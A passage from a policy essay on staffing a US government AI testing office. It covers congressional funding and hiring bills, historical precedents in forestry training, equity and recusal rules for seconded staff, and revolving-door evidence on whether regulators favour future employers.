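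### Money and hiring in the bills before Congress

CAISSI exists by executive-branch decision. Congress has never formally authorized it, as FedScoop noted when it was still called CAISI, so a commerce secretary can reorganize it and its budget is negotiated each year.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) was the fullest attempt to change this. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would have written the center into law and authorized $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. It would also have let the director charge fees to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and to the private auditors the center would license. The fees could not exceed the center's costs, and the center could spend them without a further vote in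 Congress.

The June draft would have let the commerce secretary appoint scientific, engineering and professional staff outside the usual rules on numbers, grades and pay. It would also have removed the 15-person limit and the expiry date on NIST's power to hire experts. But it kept the vice president's salary as the maximum, about one and a half times the GS-15 ceiling, so a new PhD could still have earned more at a company.

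The $100 million was also less generous than a comparison with IFP's $84 million suggests. The draft listed 27 duties for the center, from evaluating foreign models to detecting synthetic images, and the money also had to cover licensing auditors and handling incident reports. An authorization only permits Congress to spend, so the appropriations committees could have provided less. The whole section would have expired three years after enactment, which gave little assurance to anyone leaving a secure job.

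In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a different text, the FRONTIER Act. It moved the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the under secretary would have 180 days to complete three sets of rules, covering developers' safety frameworks, auditors, and the changes to a model that trigger new duties. The July text authorized no money for the office, gave it no special hiring power and allowed only narrow fees, so the under secretary would have had to recruit staff under ordinary pay rules during those 180 days.

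Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and by early December 2026 it had two rivals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The three proposals differ most in how much the government would do itself. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on private auditors for testing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses private auditors, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Models would have to meet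 federal safety standards, and the center could limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three.

Public argument over these bills has focused on the powers they would grant. When the SAFE AI sponsors released their outline, Rep. Sara Jacobs's office promised "strong government oversight" and civil penalties in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but did not mention a budget or how the government would hire the overseers. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not discuss money or hiring either. Clauses on both deserve as much attention as the power to block a release, because a federal testing requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", as the Institute for Security and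 Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes.

The SAFE AI Act would require the most government staff. If the center placed eight evaluators in each of five companies, those 40 people would cost about $14 million a year at IFP's rate. That is nearly all of the center's 2026 budget, and it doesn't include headquarters staff to build tests and check results. Under FRONTIER or MONITOR, private auditors would spare the government some of that cost, but the government would still need staff who can judge the quality of an audit. Under MONITOR, it would need them in time for every release.

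Hashim and colleagues consider timing the biggest weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The delay could help with hiring, because recruits need security clearances and a new team needs months to build its tests. But the office can use those months only if its funding and hiring powers take effect when the bill becomes law. If they start at the same time as its duties, the office will still be looking for staff during its first year as a regulator.

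## Training experts and building a profession

Higher pay can move an evaluator from a company to a government office, but it does not quickly increase the number of evaluators. A government that cannot find enough may have to help train more. Wilson wrote in 1887 that a "technically schooled civil service" would soon be indispensable, but American universities took decades to start producing one for general administration. The country also had almost no trained foresters in the 1890s, but it overcame that shortage in about ten years, largely because one government agency had jobs waiting for them.

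### From Wilson's essay to the first degree

Public administration became a taught subject through the New York Bureau of Municipal Research, a private group that investigated how the city spent its money. *Glimpsing an Alternate Construction of American Public Administration* dates the bureau to 1907. Reformers elsewhere copied it and borrowed its staff, many of whom took senior posts in other cities and never came back. According to Baruch College's *The Training School for Public Service*, this loss of staff was one reason William Allen, a founder of the bureau, decided to start a school. Mary Harriman, a railroad magnate's widow, gave $40,000, and the Training School for Public Service opened in 1911 with 25 students, including several engineers, a lawyer and a school superintendent.

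At first the school had no formal curriculum. Each student got a real assignment on arrival and had to leave if he did it badly. One graduate remembered reporting on a city council meeting where the only business was a vote of $25,000 to pave a street. The bureau then sent him to find the street, which nobody had ever paved, and after that to the city clerk's records, which showed that the city had paid for paving it every year for 25 years. The story may be exaggerated, but the exercise is good training for any auditor, who has to compare an organization's claims with its records and then with what it actually did.

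The bureau depended on donors, and in 1914 that dependence split it. To secure Rockefeller money, its board chose to drop the publicity and controversy that Allen generated, so Allen quit. A school for AI auditors that relied on donations could face the same choice, especially if the donations came from companies its graduates would audit.

Syracuse University opened its School of Citizenship and Public Affairs, now the Maxwell School, on 3 October 1924. The school describes its original one-year graduate program as the nation's first master's in public administration. Its first dean, William Mosher, had run the Training School in New York, which was the first professional school in the field. The Training School came 24 years after Wilson's essay, and the first master's degree 37 years after it. However, *The New York School of Philanthropy, the Bureau of Municipal Research* (2011) argues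 for an earlier start, because the School of Philanthropy had a similar curriculum from about 1907 before it turned to social work.

Wilson's subject probably spread slowly because no employer urgently needed it. A city that wanted a better water department could hire an engineer, and few jobs required a degree in administration.

### How the Forest Service made its own experts

Fewer than six trained foresters worked in the United States before 1891, according to the Yale Forest School's *Biographical Record of the Graduates and Former Students* (1913). That year Congress allowed the president to set aside public forests as reserves. The government then had to appoint supervisors and rangers, and most of the people it found knew little or nothing about technical forestry.

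Gifford Pinchot, who had studied in Europe's forest schools, took over the Agriculture Department's small Division of Forestry in 1898. It had 11 employees, two of them professional foresters (West 1990, *Research in the U.S.D.A. Forest Service*). Pinchot hired "student assistants", college students who wanted to become foresters, to map timber and do survey work. They earned $25 a month according to the US Forest Service's *Centennial Mini-Histories of the Forest Service*, or $40 according to the Forest History Society (2020). Even $40 a month came to only $480 a year, whereas the lowest class of male clerk in Washington had earned $1,200 a year in the 1880s. The students accepted the low pay because there was hardly any other way into the field, and many later became its leaders.

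Cornell University opened a forestry school in 1898 with four students. It had 70 by 1902–03 but closed after losing state support in a dispute over clearcutting in its forest. A private school at Biltmore, North Carolina, offered a one-year apprenticeship geared to the needs of lumber companies. Pinchot did not think he could rely on either school. In 1900 his family gave Yale $150,000 to endow a graduate school, and he and his mother added $50,000 about two years later. The US Forest Service puts the endowment at $300,000, which may include later gifts.

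The school had more trouble finding teachers than money. When the first seven students arrived in September 1900, the forestry faculty consisted of Henry Graves and James Toumey, both from Pinchot's division. MacMullen (1999), in *Planting the Seed*, doubts that Graves was qualified to teach forest measurement, one of his subjects. Visiting lecturers covered much of the rest, including one who was paid $100 for talks on roads and trails. MacMullen quotes an early verdict on this arrangement: "it was not good education". By 1906 the school had five full-time teachers, who were writing their own textbooks. European manuals were only partly useful because European forests did not burn the way American ones did.

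In July 1905, soon after Congress transferred the reserves to Pinchot's agency and it was renamed the Forest Service, the agency had 821 employees, including 153 professional foresters (Bragg 2005, *Learning the hard way*). The number of foresters had grown about 75-fold in seven years but was still a little under a fifth of the staff. Most of the work did not need a master's degree. Yale's founders had expected this, and for several years the school ran a short summer course, with no entrance examination, alongside the two-year degree.

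Yale cannot have trained all 153. Its first six classes, up to 1907, produced only 127 graduates, and 74 of them were working for the Forest Service that July. Many of the rest must have come from other schools or from among the student assistants. Yale nonetheless had a lasting influence because its graduates went on to teach. The Harvard Crimson reported in 1916 that they headed 11 of the 21 forestry schools founded since Yale's.

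The government also influenced what the schools taught by testing their graduates. According to the historian Henry Clepper, whom the US Forest Service quotes, the Civil Service Commission's written examination for junior foresters was a major influence on the schools for three decades. Teachers prepared students for the test, so the people who wrote it partly determined the curriculum.

The shortage did not last. In 1913, 15 years after Pinchot had started with two foresters, the Yale Forest School attributed its falling enrollment to the growing number of rival schools and to "keener competition for profitable employment after graduation".

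### How a trained bureau earned protection

Pinchot's bureau also became hard for politicians to overrule. Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) compares the Post Office and the departments of Agriculture and the Interior to explain why some agencies gained this independence. He calls an agency autonomous when it acts on its own wishes and politicians defer to it, even though they would prefer something else. In his account, autonomy requires a reputation, based on real ability, for doing something nobody else in government can do, and supporters who cut across party, class and region.

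His opening example is the transfer of the forest reserves. In 1903 Joseph Cannon, soon to be Speaker, denounced Pinchot's bureau on the House floor as a "cheat and a fraud". Pinchot publicized the bureau's work, convinced much of the press that its expertise was unmatched, and assembled a coalition that included women's clubs, the Sierra Club, western ranchers' organizations and the National Board of Trade. In 1905 Pinchot won the transfer over Cannon's opposition. He then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that were not in the law.

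Carpenter contrasts this with agencies that had more formal power but less ability. The Interior Department controlled vast lands and more than $100 million for irrigation, but it lost the forests to Pinchot. In 1913 Congress ordered the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroad regulator, to value the railroads' property, and the law doubled the commission's size. Congress expected the work to take a decade, but the commission lacked analysts, and even its crudest estimates were not ready until 1933. An AI testing office that has 180 days by law to write rules could face similar delays if it lacks analysts.

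Carpenter's account of Harvey Wiley, the Agriculture Department's chief chemist, is a closer precedent for AI testing than the forestry story. Wiley campaigned for a national food and drug law for twenty years, sending Congress data from his bureau's studies and lecturing around the country. More than a hundred organizations backed his bill, including groups of doctors and farmers and an association of official chemists, and it became law in 1906. His influence depended on findings that Congress could not easily get elsewhere. An AI testing office could build a reputation the same way, by publishing sound results on several companies' models and correcting its mistakes in public.

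It is difficult to tell how much of the protection came from reputation, because Pinchot was also a close friend of President Theodore Roosevelt, and an agency that wins political fights will look more capable afterwards. His standing did not save his job under the next president, Taft, who dismissed him in January 1910 after he publicly attacked the administration. Taft then appointed Graves, the director of the Yale school, so a trained forester still led the agency after its founder left.

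Pinchot also went well beyond Wilson's idea that officials should serve the policy of elected leaders, by organizing outside groups to change that policy. Doing the same would be riskier for a testing office, because campaigning for more power would give its critics a reason to suspect it of exaggerating the dangers.

### Foresters had fewer other offers

The Forest Service could expect many of the people it trained to stay. In 1907 it employed 58 percent of Yale's forestry graduates, and most of the class of 1905 had joined straight from school. AI researchers work mainly for companies, which also own the models and most of the computing power. When a government trains an evaluator, those companies will immediately want to hire that person.

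Even government forestry lost staff to industry where companies could use their skills. The Forest Products Laboratory opened in Madison, Wisconsin, in 1910 to find better uses for wood. A history of the laboratory's first half-century, which West cites, lists four recurring troubles, including inadequate budgets and the loss of staff to private industry.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. In the long run, the number of trained people an office can keep is roughly

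staff = trainees per year × share who join × average years they stay

IFP's full version of the American center would have about 150 people doing direct work. An office of that size would need 26 trainees a year if 58 percent of them joined, as at Yale, and stayed ten years, but 250 a year if 20 percent joined and stayed three years. The ten years, the 20 percent and the three years are assumptions, but a training program for AI evaluators has to be much bigger than the office it serves.

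Trainees who take jobs outside government can still contribute to auditing. Some will run safety tests inside companies, where they can help auditors because they know what good evidence looks like, and others will join independent testing groups or teach. A government that wants to hire more of them can require them to work for it in return for funding. The National Science Foundation's CyberCorps program pays for cybersecurity degrees, and graduates owe the government a period of service as long as their scholarship. The same terms would suit AI evaluation, but they would bring people in for only two or three years and could not be relied on to produce the senior staff who train the next group.

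Early access to several companies' models helps a government office recruit, and it is also good training. IFP expects the American center's staff to work with classified information as well. A company's evaluators know their own model far better, but they rarely see what intelligence agencies know about attackers. But two years of such experience would also make the staff more attractive to companies.

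### What a profession of AI auditors would need

Foresters formed the Society of American Foresters in 1900, the same year the Yale school was founded, and first met in Pinchot's house in Washington. They had textbooks within a few years, as well as a common entrance examination for government work and a career path from fieldwork to running an agency. AI auditing has some of these elements in 2026, but they are not yet connected.

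Shared methods are the most advanced part of the profession. In May 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, free software for running evaluations. The evaluator supplies a set of problems, the steps the model should follow, and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the model and logs what it did, so a second office can repeat the test and look for differences. But two teams can use the same software and still disagree because one is better at eliciting what the model can do. A professional standard would have to cover elicitation too, including how many attempts to allow, how much computing to use, and how many transcripts a person must read before reporting that a model cannot do something.

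Much of the knowledge that auditors need also exists already, but it is scattered across statistics, computer security, educational testing and the sciences in which a model might be dangerous. Newcomers would benefit most from a casebook of evaluations that went wrong, with the original data, so that they could look for errors such as a broken tool or a faulty answer key themselves. Companies and government offices have little incentive to publish their failures, and some cases about weapons would have to stay secret. A government could require its own office to release its other cases after a delay.

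Entry standards are further behind. In 2025, ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, launched an AI auditing credential for people who already hold an audit qualification. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published the same year, sets competence requirements for firms that certify companies' AI management systems. Both deal mainly with procedures and controls, so someone could meet them without ever having tested whether a model can help with a cyberattack. The rules for auditors promised in the FRONTIER Act do not exist yet because the bill has not passed.

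A degree requirement would be a mistake at this stage. Samuel Record left Yale's forestry course without finishing, passed the civil service examination and rose to run the national forest in Arkansas. Yale hired him to teach in 1910, and he eventually became dean of the school. An AI testing office could choose staff with a practical test, which would let in people like him. If the office published old versions of the test, universities would have a definite standard to teach to, much as the forestry schools did, though some would teach only what was on the test.

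An AI auditor's duties to the public are probably the hardest part of the profession to settle. An auditor should disclose ties to the developer, report results that the client or the minister dislikes, and refuse to sign a conclusion that the tests do not support. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organizations, has made a good start with AEF-1, its published standard on independence, access and transparency. But no professional body can yet bar an AI evaluator from practice for hiding a result, so these duties have force only where an employment contract or a law includes them.

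Evaluators also need a career path that lasts for decades. Early foresters could build careers by moving between employers. By 1906, Alfred Akerman, from Yale's first forestry class, had taught at the school, worked for the Forest Service, served as state forester in Connecticut and then Massachusetts, and become a professor in Georgia. An AI testing office of 40 or 100 people has only a few senior posts, so evaluators would also have to move between employers, including other agencies, universities and independent testers. NIST's senior scientific posts already let a few researchers rise without managing large staffs.

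Training for newcomers is growing, mostly outside government. MATS pairs new researchers with experienced AI safety mentors for about three months, and ARENA, a short course in London, teaches programmers skills that include building evaluations. The Polytechnic University of Valencia announced a postgraduate program in AI evaluation for 2026. In the United States, IFP wants Congress to pass the EPIC Act, which would create a nonprofit foundation to support NIST. Industry and philanthropies could use the foundation to fund fellowships on a scale that NIST cannot manage alone.

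Forestry offers some guidance about taking industry's money. In 1905 the National Lumber Manufacturers' Association began raising an endowment, which reached $100,000, for a chair of lumbering at Yale, and a committee of lumbermen advised on the course. Yale could not have afforded the post otherwise, and students got to practice on company land. But the chair also brought the industry's interest in using timber into the curriculum, which MacMullen notes later caused controversy. AI companies have a more direct stake, because fellows at an AI testing office might soon be judging the companies' models. The foundation should pool company gifts, give donors no say over who gets fellowships or what fellows study, and publish the amounts.

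### Whether a curriculum can keep up

One objection is that AI changes too quickly to teach. A student who starts a two-year degree today will graduate into a field with different models and probably different tests, and a syllabus that needs a committee's approval will always be out of date.

This is a good argument against a fixed syllabus, and Yale never really had one. In its first years, the school taught a lot of botany, geology and zoology but fairly little forestry. It added a summer term of fieldwork in 1904 because classroom teaching of measurement and tree growing had failed, and moved the senior fieldwork to a new site in 1905 because students already knew the old one too well. By 1911 it required applicants to have studied the general sciences, which let it nearly double the required work in growing and managing forests. American forestry schools did not hold a conference on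 standardizing their training until December 1909, more than nine years after Yale opened, and did not publish a plan until 1912.

AI models change faster than trees, so this experience applies only in part. Instructions for getting the best out of a particular model may be useless within months, but knowing how to design a fair comparison, estimate the uncertainty in a score, notice that a test measures the wrong thing, or explain a doubtful result to a minister should stay useful much longer. Universities are suited to teaching those lasting skills. It is better for evaluators to learn the skills that date quickly on live work beside someone experienced, as the students of the New York bureau did.

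Graves remembered "tremendous pressure for a short-cut education" in forestry's early years, when a young man with little training could easily get a government job. The school resisted because it wanted graduates who could develop the field as well as fill its vacancies. AI testing offices need people sooner than a two-year degree can produce them, so they will have to start with apprentices and short courses, as Pinchot did with his student assistants. They should later send some of those people back for deeper training, or the offices will be full of staff trained on outdated tools.

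A settled profession can also agree on something false. Early in the twentieth century, some timber owners in northern California burned the undergrowth to reduce the danger of large fires. Professional foresters treated the practice as a threat to fire protection, and the Forest Service later made it policy to put fires out as fast as possible. According to West, the agency changed its rule on containing every fire by the next morning only in 1971, when it also allowed some planned burning. The foresters had learned the same doctrine at a few closely connected schools, and the people who disagreed were mostly outside the profession.

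AI auditors could make a similar mistake if one small group wrote the textbook, the entrance test and the standard. Auditors' qualifications should therefore expire after a year or two, and auditors should have to pass a new practical test on a current model to renew them. Some examiners should come from outside the main testing offices, and offices should pay outsiders to look for dangers that the approved methods miss.

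## Short service and moves between government and AI companies

Wilson wanted trained officials to serve "during good behavior", which could mean a whole career, but people who test AI models for a government may stay only a few years. An office that pays far less than industry cannot count on keeping them, and some of its best recruits will soon leave for the companies whose models they tested. The office loses months of work with each departure, and the prospect of a company job may influence how hard an evaluator tests that company's models.

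### Routes into a short stay

| Route | Usual length | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term federal job | More than one year, up to four | The agency |
| Secondment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Up to two years, with two more possible | Often the home organization, with the agency repaying some or all of it |
| Guest researcher | By agreement | Usually the home organization |
| US Tech Force | Two years | The agency |

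The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow people from universities, other governments, federally funded research centers and some nonprofits. Borrowed staff keep their jobs and can keep their salaries. AI companies cannot lend staff under this law. In December 2025, CAISI also invited experts to come as guest researchers or through collaborations with nonprofits.

OPM announced the US Tech Force that same month. It recruits early-career engineers for agencies across the government. LawAI's *US Tech Force* gives a target of about 1,000 a year. About 30 companies, including Microsoft and the weapons maker Anduril, agreed to supply managers for the program, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). These managers become full-time government employees but take leave from their companies instead of resigning.

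The program has been slow to fill. By May 2026 OPM had hired roughly 200 people, but only 10 had started work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November. At that pace of nearly 90 a month, the first cohort would reach its goal of 1,000 in about another six months. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained that onboarding takes too long, and another official blamed veterans' preference in federal hiring. A central pool spares each agency from running its own hiring competition, but it does little to reduce the delays that follow.

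Kupor plans to add versions of the Tech Force for particular departments, like the one NASA already has. A version for AI evaluation would suit the American testing office better than a general pool of software engineers, because it could test applicants on the work they would do.

OPM has not decided whether it wants these people to stay. In remarks published by OPM, Kupor said he expected many of them to move to private companies after two years, but he also wanted the government to have such talent "long term". A House bill would give technology fellows a faster path to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). LawAI suggests using non-competitive eligibility, which lets an agency hire a former fellow permanently without a new open competition. This seems sensible as long as the fellows were first hired through open competition,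 because two years of observed work is better evidence of ability than an interview.

### What a short stay costs

Suppose an evaluator stays for T months and needs the first r months to learn the job, and the post then stays vacant for v months. The share of time in which the post produces useful work is

productive share = (T − r) / (T + v)

If a new hire takes three months to learn the job and the post stays vacant for six months between hires, a 24-month stay means a trained person fills the post for 21 of every 30 months, or 70 percent of the time. A 60-month stay raises that to 57 of every 66 months, or 86 percent.

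| Length of stay | Share with a six-month vacancy | Share with a one-month vacancy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 50% | 69% |
| 24 months | 70% | 84% |
| 36 months | 79% | 89% |
| 60 months | 86% | 93% |

An office with 40 posts that takes six months to fill each vacancy would have about 28 evaluators doing useful work at any time if they stayed two years, and it would have to recruit 16 people a year. If they stayed five years, it would have about 35 doing useful work and would have to recruit about seven a year.

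Most of the loss comes from the vacancy, so an office can recover much of it by hiring faster. A two-year stay with a one-month vacancy is almost as productive as a five-year stay with slow hiring. Fixed terms help because the office knows the leaving date in advance and can choose a successor early. An evaluator who resigns for a better offer may give only a few weeks' notice.

These figures probably overstate the value of short stays. Three months of learning is too little for someone who must wait for a security clearance, and the formula omits the time colleagues spend training new staff. It also counts every productive month equally, although an evaluator in their fourth year may spot problems that a newcomer would miss.

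New recruits are also easier to dismiss because they are usually on probation for their first year or two in federal service, which is half or all of a two-year stay. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* reports that about a quarter of the federal government's AI job listings dated from 2024 or later, so many recent hires were still on probation when mass dismissals began in February 2025.

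The main argument for short stays is that knowledge of the field goes out of date. Someone who left an AI company last month knows how its engineers currently train models and get the best performance out of them. Suppose an evaluator's usefulness falls after the learning period by a fixed share of its starting level each year. If a post stays empty for six months between evaluators, two-year and five-year stays produce the same amount of work when the fall is about 11 percent a year, and two-year stays produce more when it is faster. If the post is empty for only one month, the break-even rate is about 6 percent.

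Nobody has measured this rate for AI evaluators, and it surely differs between jobs. It is probably well above 11 percent a year for inside knowledge of one company's methods and well below that for skill at designing experiments. An office could therefore keep permanent staff for methods, records and management, and hire people on short terms for elicitation and attacking models.

### Shares, recusal and later jobs

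People who come from AI companies often hold equity in them. Federal employees cannot take part in official decisions that would directly affect their own finances or those of their families or business partners (Fortune, 2026). An evaluator who owns shares in a company therefore cannot test its models if the result could affect the share price, and may also be barred from testing a close competitor's models. The ethics rules exempt small holdings of publicly traded shares but not of private ones. The Federation of American Scientists names such holdings as a further obstacle to hiring top researchers.

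The cleanest solution is to sell the shares. The tax code makes this easier by letting officials postpone capital gains tax when they sell to comply with ethics rules. They must get a certificate from the Office of Government Ethics before selling, and put the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. For a recruit with $2 million of shares that cost almost nothing, the certificate would postpone a federal tax bill of up to about $476,000.

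That relief does not help people who cannot sell their shares, and a private company may restrict sales. Employees who resign also typically forfeit unvested shares, which they have not yet worked long enough to own. A recruit could lose more from this forfeiture than from the cut in salary.

The government has dealt with this for Tech Force managers by letting them keep their shares. When the program began, Kupor said they would not have to sell them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025). The Justice Department later cleared the managers to keep unvested shares while on leave from their companies, as Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reports. Cynthia Brown, an ethics lawyer at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, objected that such people "may still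 be beholden to an outside employer". Kupor has said he is not worried about the ethics issues and that OPM would set up guardrails.

His confidence is reasonable for an engineer replacing an old payments system, because little of that work will affect the value of a technology company, but it would be misplaced in an AI testing office. A manager who has unvested shares in a developer and a job to return to there should have no part in judging that developer's models or its rivals'.

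Staff who have sold all their financial holdings may still have to recuse themselves, which means staying out of a particular case. Executive-branch ethics rules normally keep employees away from matters involving a company they left within the past year, unless the agency decides that its need for them outweighs the concern about their impartiality. Without that permission, an evaluator who came straight from a developer for a two-year term could not test the models they know best during the first year. Recusal can also leave small teams short of staff. If four of the six people on a cyber team came from the same developer in the past year, only two could test its models.

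Federal law also mostly lets former officials take jobs with companies they oversaw, but it restricts what they can do afterward. They can never represent anyone before the government on a specific case they worked on personally, and senior officials face a further waiting period. For one year, Robert Khuzami, a former SEC enforcement director, could not appear before the agency on behalf of his new law firm's clients. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that he could still advise them behind the scenes. The SEC also requires former staff to file a disclosure if they represent a client before it within two years of leaving, according to The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*.

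These rules were written with lawyers and lobbyists in mind and would hardly affect an evaluator who joins a company's research team and never contacts the old office. A more useful rule for evaluators requires federal employees to stay out of matters that affect a company once they begin discussing a job with it.

### The dispute over seconded White House staff

Organizations that lend staff to the government have their own funders, and in 2026 this led to an argument about the Biden White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, a senior White House adviser, used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits,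 and the government reimbursed the university every month.

The center got almost all its money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's main donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the White House.

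Buchanan helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. Critics see this as a conflict of interest. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, complained to federal agencies that borrowed AI fellows might be shaping policy to benefit their organizations' funders. He also claimed that large AI companies were influencing the administration "from the inside".

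Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and taken direction only from Biden and senior aides. He said the act exists to bring technical academics into government, and that Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner concedes that the ties do not mean donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

The documents do not establish Cruz's stronger claim. No AI company lent or paid Buchanan, and the government covered the cost of his work. Anthropic's later support for export controls does not show that it helped create them. The milder complaint is more convincing, because if one foundation pays for much of a small field, agencies that borrow experts from that field will mostly hear views the foundation likes, even if everyone involved is honest.

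Conflict-of-interest law does little about this, because it covers an employer's financial interests but not those of the employer's donors. In 2025 Moskovitz reduced his own conflict by moving his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

The U.S. Senate bill that would double the number of NIST's expert hires would also regulate "temporary fellows", which it defines as people who work for an agency without being federal employees. Before a fellow began AI work under the bill, the fellow and the agency head would have to certify that the fellow would not perform inherently governmental functions, such as setting policy. The agency's inspector general would report every year on how many fellows the agency had, who paid them, what they did and which legal authority it used.

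An audit like this would be useful but would miss the main link in dispute. In Buchanan's case, it might have listed Georgetown as the payer but not the foundation that funded the center there. It would also leave out Tech Force managers, because they are federal employees. Congress could close both gaps by asking for the main funders of each lending organization and including anyone with a right to return to a company.

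The ban on governmental functions would suit a testing office fairly well, because a guest researcher could build and run a test while a permanent official decided what to report. But the official would have to understand the test, so the office could not rely on guests for all its technical knowledge.

### What regulators do when industry may hire them

Moves from government to the technology industry are easy to find. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, returned to the data company Palantir in 2026 (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*). *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) lists such moves for a campaign group. Lists like this show that the moves happen, but to find out whether they change decisions, researchers have to compare what officials did while still in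 office.

The best evidence of leniency comes from the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether inventors get patents, and many later join the law firms that file the applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched just over a million applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who handled them and the firms that later hired some of those examiners. In simplified form, they estimate

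grant = β × (firm later hires this examiner) + examiner effect + firm effect + year effect

The examiner effect controls for some examiners being more generous than others, and the firm effect controls for some firms filing better applications. So β measures whether examiners treat their future employers better than other applicants. The office distributes applications almost at random among the examiners in each technical unit, so examiners probably did not pick easy cases from firms they liked.

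Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. They also granted 6.2 to 11 percent more to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, which suggests they were trying to please several possible employers. The favoritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. The patents granted to future employers were also weaker, since later patents cited them 21 to 27 percent less often.

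Tabakovic and Wollmann also found that examiners who later left the patent office were more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern. Together, these findings are strong evidence that the prospect of a job affected decisions, although they do not show that anyone made a deal.

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) found nearly the opposite among SEC lawyers. The study followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent left for private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages collected and by whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution or charged the chief executive personally.

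Lawyers who left the SEC for firms that often defend clients against it had been tougher than their colleagues. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a firm in the middle of the range for such work, the cases of those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile had 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. deHaan and colleagues see this as evidence that lawyers worked hard to build and display skills that these firms wanted. The result held when the study controlled for education, experience and a lawyer's likelihood of leaving, which makes it less likely that better lawyers just won both tougher outcomes and better jobs.

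There were also signs of leniency. Some outcomes were weaker when lawyers who later joined the specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or when they joined firms with many former SEC staff. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither tougher nor softer than others, but that comparison used a smaller sample.

The study covers only cases that the SEC decided to bring. An investigator at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that contacts between current and former SEC staff often begin long before a case reaches litigation. If a lawyer dropped an investigation to please a future employer, that case would not be in the data. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judge the research on SEC staff moves inconclusive.

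Differences between the two jobs could explain the results. A patent examiner's decision draws little attention, and supervisors mostly approve it without close review. The law firm that may hire the examiner benefits directly when a patent is granted. An SEC lawyer argues against experienced opponents in cases that other firms can follow, so tough work shows potential employers the lawyer's skill. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) also argues that the effects vary by agency.

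The only direct evidence on federal AI officials is thin. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (2026) looked at 27 former chief AI officers of federal agencies and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers. This slightly eases the concern that officials use public office to change careers. But an evaluator who came from an AI company and returned to one would also be continuing an existing career, so the finding offers no reassurance about such moves. Chief AI officers also differ from auditors because they mainly oversee how their own agencies use AI, and the study did not examine whether they favored anyone while in office.

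### When to expect leniency from AI evaluators

The patent result is the better guide when one person makes a choice that few others check and that benefits a company that could hire that person. Elicitation fits this description. An evaluator who stops after five attempts instead of fifty can truthfully report that the model failed the task, and only people who read the logs will know how little effort went into the test.

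Location makes this worse. Patent examiners favored firms near their future employers, and CAISI's offices are in downtown San Francisco and Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so an evaluator there may see several of the companies being tested as possible employers. The evaluator could be lenient with all of them, and comparing results between companies would not reveal the leniency.

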